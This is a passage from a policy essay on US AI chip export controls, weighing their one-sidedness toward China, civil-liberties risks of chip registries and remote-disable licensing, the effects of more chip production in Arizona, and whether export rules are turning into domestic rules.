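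Treaties based on compute are harder to separate from the controls. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review discussed a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. A chip register would look especially suspicious because the government proposing it already uses chip sales records to decide which Chinese companies to deny chips.

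### Rules that bind foreign buyers only

The Cairo Review also describes how researchers first discussed restricting compute as a way to keep anyone from misusing advanced AI, and how US officials then applied the idea mainly to China. If a very large training run is dangerous in itself, for example because the developer might lose control of the model, the danger does not depend on where the developer's parent company is headquartered. The American chip rules, however, depend heavily on that and on where the chips are. McGuire pointed out that DeepSeek could legally train a model entirely on American companies' servers, and it still can if those servers are in the United States.

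Defenders of the controls often describe them as a means to national advantage. McGuire said the aim was "as large of a lead as possible over China". CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* presents them as half of a strategy. The other half, industrial policy at home and partnerships abroad, is meant to widen the gap in compute. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy publication, goes further and argues that the Trump administration uses the American lead in chips for "grander imperial ambitions", by promoting American chips, data storage and models around the world as a package. The November rule partly fits this description because it exempts qualifying companies with American parents from a licence requirement that their Malaysian and Brazilian competitors face.

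A defender of the controls can answer that the American lead itself makes the world safer. In the future that Scher and Thiergart describe, a government with no close rival could make its developers slow down with little risk of being overtaken. Aarne and Petrie argue that whoever has the most compute will continue to have the most capable models, and can use them to defend against dangerous models that others build with less. Both arguments assume that the leader is careful. In September Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the American lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

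American developers do face some government control, however. Besides California's SB 53, Woodward and Rogoyski describe a June 2026 executive order that created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. They also cite reports that other leading developers had let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. These measures apply to finished models, which were trained without a federal limit on compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside AI companies with continuing access to training. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* notes that this is not current US regulation. In the same article, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service,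 although no outside evaluator follows the training as it happens.

It is fair to call the chip rules one-sided, but that is a poor reason to repeal them. Repeal would give Chinese developers more compute without restricting American developers. The one-sidedness is a reason to add domestic rules, and export controls should not be counted as a substitute for them.

### Using the same tools at home

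Sastry and colleagues made the fullest case for compute governance, but they also gave some of the main arguments against extending it. They warned that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse tools such as chip registries. Ansari cites a warning by Heim, Anderljung and Belfield that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and that central control over compute could entrench those who already have power.

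Export licensing gives officials wide discretion. They can refuse a licence because they judge a sale too risky, without proving wrongdoing, and the 2018 Act exempts most decisions from the main statute under which courts review federal agencies. The refused buyer is usually a foreign company. If Congress copied this system for domestic use, officials would have the same discretion over American hospitals, universities, newspapers and political opponents that needed compute.

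Limits built into chips would make this power stronger. Ansari describes a proposal called offline licensing, in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. A company with 100,000 such chips would then have the computing power of 1,000. An official could harm the company without accusing it of anything, just by delaying the renewal. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic, for which Commerce published no criteria, shows how quickly an administration can act in this way. Some designers would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out the details.

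Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing". The same machines and networks do ordinary work, so to govern AI compute in general, a state would have to control all of those machines and networks. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position. Belfield replies that regulators need to watch only five to ten very large companies that each train a leading model once or twice a year, and that everyone below the threshold would be left alone.

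That reply holds as long as leading models need enormous clusters. Start-ups have already trained models on machines spread across continents, though these models have at most 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. One of them, INTELLECT-1, exchanged data between sites only once every 38 minutes. If this method worked for much larger models, regulators would have to lower the threshold, which would bring many more users under regulation. Ansari also cites Puri's warning that lowering thresholds to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

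BIS has a poor record of raising its thresholds as chips improve, so the fear for ordinary users is reasonable. How serious it is depends on the tool. A duty to report clusters of 100,000 H100s would affect very few owners and would not let officials refuse anyone. A licence to run each chip, like the one Representative Foster plans to propose, would affect every owner and give officials the power that Sastry and colleagues feared.

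### What more American production would change

If companies made more AI chips in Phoenix, BIS would depend less on the direct product rule, and exporters would less often need a second permit from Taiwan. US officials could inspect a plant in Phoenix under American law, whereas they need the Taiwanese government's consent to inspect one in Taiwan. If Congress required manufacturers to register every AI chip or build in a location check, officials could enforce the requirement at the factory.

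Congress would still have to create any such duty, however many chips Arizona made. More factories would make a domestic law easier to enforce, but they might make it harder to pass because more workers and investors would depend on the chip industry.

A register at American plants would also cover only part of the supply for years. If Arizona came to make 30% of AI chips, its records would not help investigators trace a smuggled chip from the other 70%, which smugglers would prefer. To trace those chips, American officials would still depend on Taiwan's cooperation or on whatever TSMC had to report under the export rules.

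The effect on allies' influence is harder to predict. Belfield lists Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as producers whose cooperation the current controls require. Taiwan has the most to lose, because its government would have no say over the export of chips that never entered its territory. The others would lose less, because Arizona's plants need lithography machines from ASML, equipment from Japan and memory from South Korea, and the machines need servicing for as long as they run. TSMC would also remain a Taiwanese company with its most important plants in Taiwan.

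If allies did lose influence, the United States could tighten its export controls with less negotiation, but other countries would have more trouble holding it to a treaty. Belfield expects members of the Secure Chips Agreement to refuse chips to a "compute haven", a country that offers large amounts of compute without oversight. They could not threaten the United States with a refusal of chips if it made all its own. They could still withhold machines and parts, but that would take much longer to work.

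Foreign buyers might also become more cautious. After Anthropic withdrew its models in June, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A European cloud company that bought chips from Taiwan would already be subject to US rules, but if it bought from Phoenix, US customs officers could also hold the shipment at the airport. It is uncertain whether this would be enough to make Europe pay for its own chip plants, as it paid for its own satellites.

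### Have export rules become domestic rules?

Woodward and Rogoyski describe how export law moved from chips to model weights and then, in June 2026, to the use of a running model. Several of the ideas that export rules share with domestic rules started on the domestic side, so domestic chip rules would not simply be the next step in that expansion.

| Idea | Where the US government first used or proposed it | Where it went next | Position in early December 2026 |
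|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁶ training operations | Domestic reporting duty, 2023 | Export control on model weights, January 2025 | Both are gone; California uses the threshold in SB 53 |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Proposed rule for American cloud companies, 2024 | Export rule on foreign data centres, November 2026 | In force for data centres abroad |
| TPP threshold for chips | Export rules, 2023 | Proposals for domestic registers and licences | No domestic rule |
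| Location checks on chips | Chip Security Act, for chips sent abroad | Proposals for domestic use | Not yet law; the bill excludes chips in the United States |
| Government control over access to AI models | Export letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Review of models before release, June 2026 | Letter lifted; review process created |

The first two ideas moved from domestic policy into export policy, and the federal government then abandoned the domestic versions. The last row is the closest example of an export rule becoming a domestic one, but the letter and the executive order appeared in the same month. The government may have adopted both because it feared how the models could be used in a cyberattack, in which case neither led to the other.

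Federal officials also dropped the proposed quarterly reports on large clusters, as well as the AI Diffusion Rule and its requirement that American operators keep half their compute in the United States. Meanwhile, the chip controls stayed in place through a change of president, and BIS extended them to rented compute. One likely reason is that export controls target a rival, while domestic requirements fall on American companies that can lobby against them.

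History gives little support to the idea that export controls must lead to domestic controls. The United States limited exports of powerful computers throughout the 1990s but never required Americans to have a licence to own one. Its limits on exporting strong encryption, which the government largely dismantled around 2000, did affect domestic users, because some software companies sold the same weakened product at home to avoid maintaining two versions. If chipmakers did the same with location checks, American buyers would own chips with tracking features even though no law required them.

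Congress's new bills mostly don't cover domestic chips. Of the four that American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reviews (the MATCH, Remote Access Security, Chip Security and AI Overwatch Acts), only the Remote Access Security Act could readily apply to chips in American data centres. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the act would clarify that export law covers some foreign use of compute in the United States, and applying it would require more customer checks.

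Those checks could spread to Americans, because a cloud company in the US cannot pick out its foreign customers without asking all its customers who they are. Anthropic had the same problem in June. A law about foreign access could therefore create an identity check for every large user of American compute, although it would not limit what Americans did with the chips.

Cooperation with China could also lead to domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the new incident channel could work. California already requires such reports. If Congress adopted a national requirement for this reason, it would result from an agreement with China and have little to do with the chip controls.
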